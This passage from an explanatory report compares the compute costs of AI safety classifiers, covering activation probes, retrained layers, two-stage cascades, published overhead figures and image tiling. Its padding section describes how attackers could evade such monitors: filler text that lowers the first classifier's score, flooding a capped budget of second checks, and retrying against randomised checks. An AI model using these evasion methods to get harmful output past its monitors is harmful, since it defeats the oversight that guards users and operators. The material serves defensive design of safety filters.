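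Pooling the scores adds very little computing. Averaging over a window that starts at every token takes only a few additions per token, whereas running a guard on each of those windows in isolation took nearly 900 times as much computing as one pass. But the probe lacks the guarantee that isolated windows give.

Adding a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses another firm's model through an ordinary API can't add one. The probe also has to be trained for the particular model it monitors.

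Some classifiers need more computing than a probe but less than a separate guard. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large model to classify prompts and shared all the earlier layers with the model being monitored. They estimated that this takes about 4% of the computing needed to run the monitored model, compared with 0.1% for a probe and 25% for the largest of their smaller, separate classifiers. The 4% and 0.1% figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential. The retrained layer detected harmful prompts about as well as the 25% classifier. Probes and retrained layers would also be faster for checking outputs because they can run while the model computes the next token, whereas a separate classifier adds a delay of at least one pass.

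### What cascades save

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one on the doubtful cases. If the two classifiers cost $C_1$ and $C_2$ per output, and the first escalates a share $f$ of outputs to the second, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

Published savings are easy to misread because they use different baselines.

| System | Reported cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
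| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 23.7% more | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no classifiers |
| Exchange classifier | About 50% more | Anthropic's previous classifiers |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5.4 times cheaper | Single exchange classifier |
| Cascade of a probe and a guard model | Over 40 times cheaper | Single exchange classifier |
| The same probe cascade | About 1% more | Claude Opus 4.0 with no classifiers |
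| Gemini probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash | About a fiftieth of the cost | Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt |

Most of the 23.7% comes from checking prompts. Sharma and colleagues calculated the figure from the prices of Anthropic's models and 1,000 real conversations, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. Separate classifiers of the same size process the input and the output, so the output accounts for only about 3% of their computation, or 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points.

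The 3% share for checking outputs is probably too low for a filter that scores text as it arrives, because it was calculated for a classifier that reads each finished answer in one go. The exchange classifier's larger model for judging answers raised total computation by half, which would hardly be possible if output checks were only 3% of the work.

The 5.4-fold saving comes partly from the cascade and partly from an updated version of the second classifier, which already used a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, slightly less than the 2.3-fold saving the formula predicts. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average compute is $0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43$ of that needed to run the second on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of this average, so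 escalating less traffic would save little.

Replacing the first classifier with a probe removes nearly all of that 77%. With the probe's 5.5% escalation rate, the whole system used about an eighth as much computing as the earlier cascade. The 1% overhead in the table comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and applies to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The same filter would add a larger percentage to a model that takes less computing to run.

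Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds. It passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. They give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If those prompts were of average length, sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so 3% fits the reported saving better. Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error again.

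### How padding raises the bill

Padding increases the computing a filter needs because there is more text to score. With a streaming classifier or a probe, the computing rises roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The operator also uses computing to generate the padding, so the filter's share of the total need not grow much.

In a cascade, the computing required can grow faster than the output's length. If the first classifier escalates an output whenever any segment looks suspicious, long outputs are more likely to reach the second classifier, and they take more computing to score there. If each harmless segment has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering escalation, the second classifier receives about 1% of 10-segment outputs and 63% of 1,000-segment outputs. If it reads the whole output, its average computing per output is about 6,300 times greater for the 1,000-segment outputs,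 although they are only 100 times longer.

The share of outputs escalated can understate how much computing the second classifier does if those outputs are longer than the rest. If 5.5% of outputs are escalated and they are ten times as long as the others, they contain 37% of the tokens. An operator should set the threshold using the share of tokens escalated, measured on long outputs.

An attacker could also deliberately increase the amount of computing needed by getting the model to include a harmless passage that looks suspicious enough to escalate. Sending only the flagged segment and its neighbours to the second classifier limits the damage, because each false alarm then takes the same amount of computing however long the output is. A fixed limit on the number of second checks is riskier. If the operator raises the threshold whenever few checks remain, an attacker can flood the system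 with suspicious but harmless outputs until a harmful one no longer qualifies for a second check. Randomly choosing which outputs to check would also let an attacker retry until a harmful output gets through. Kramár and colleagues warn about this weakness in randomised cascades and note that the version of their cascade with the lowest error needs no randomness.

Padding can also reduce the computing a cascade uses while making it less safe. If filler lowers the first classifier's score enough, the output never reaches the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to fool the weaker classifier. The first stage therefore has to provide most of the resistance to padding, which is a reason to use a probe there that takes the maximum score across windows, and to set a low threshold for escalation. An upper threshold like the one in the Gemini cascade also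 helps, because a second classifier weakened by padding can't overrule a very high score from the first.

### Tiles in images

Scoring an image in tiles takes more computing, relative to scoring it whole, than scoring a text in windows does. Windows without overlap contain the same text that a whole-text filter would process, but a whole-image filter that shrinks the picture first doesn't process most of the detail that tiles preserve.

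Suppose a classifier accepts images of 512 by 512 pixels. It can score a 2,048-pixel square picture in one pass by shrinking it. Scoring the 16 separate tiles from the earlier example, plus the shrunken picture for context, takes 17 passes. With the 49 half-overlapping tiles instead, it takes 50. A 4,096-pixel square picture needs 225 overlapping tiles, and a one-minute video at that resolution, sampled once a second, needs 13,500. A first classifier that uses less compute could reduce that number by choosing which tiles the main classifier scores, with the same risk of missing regions as region proposals.
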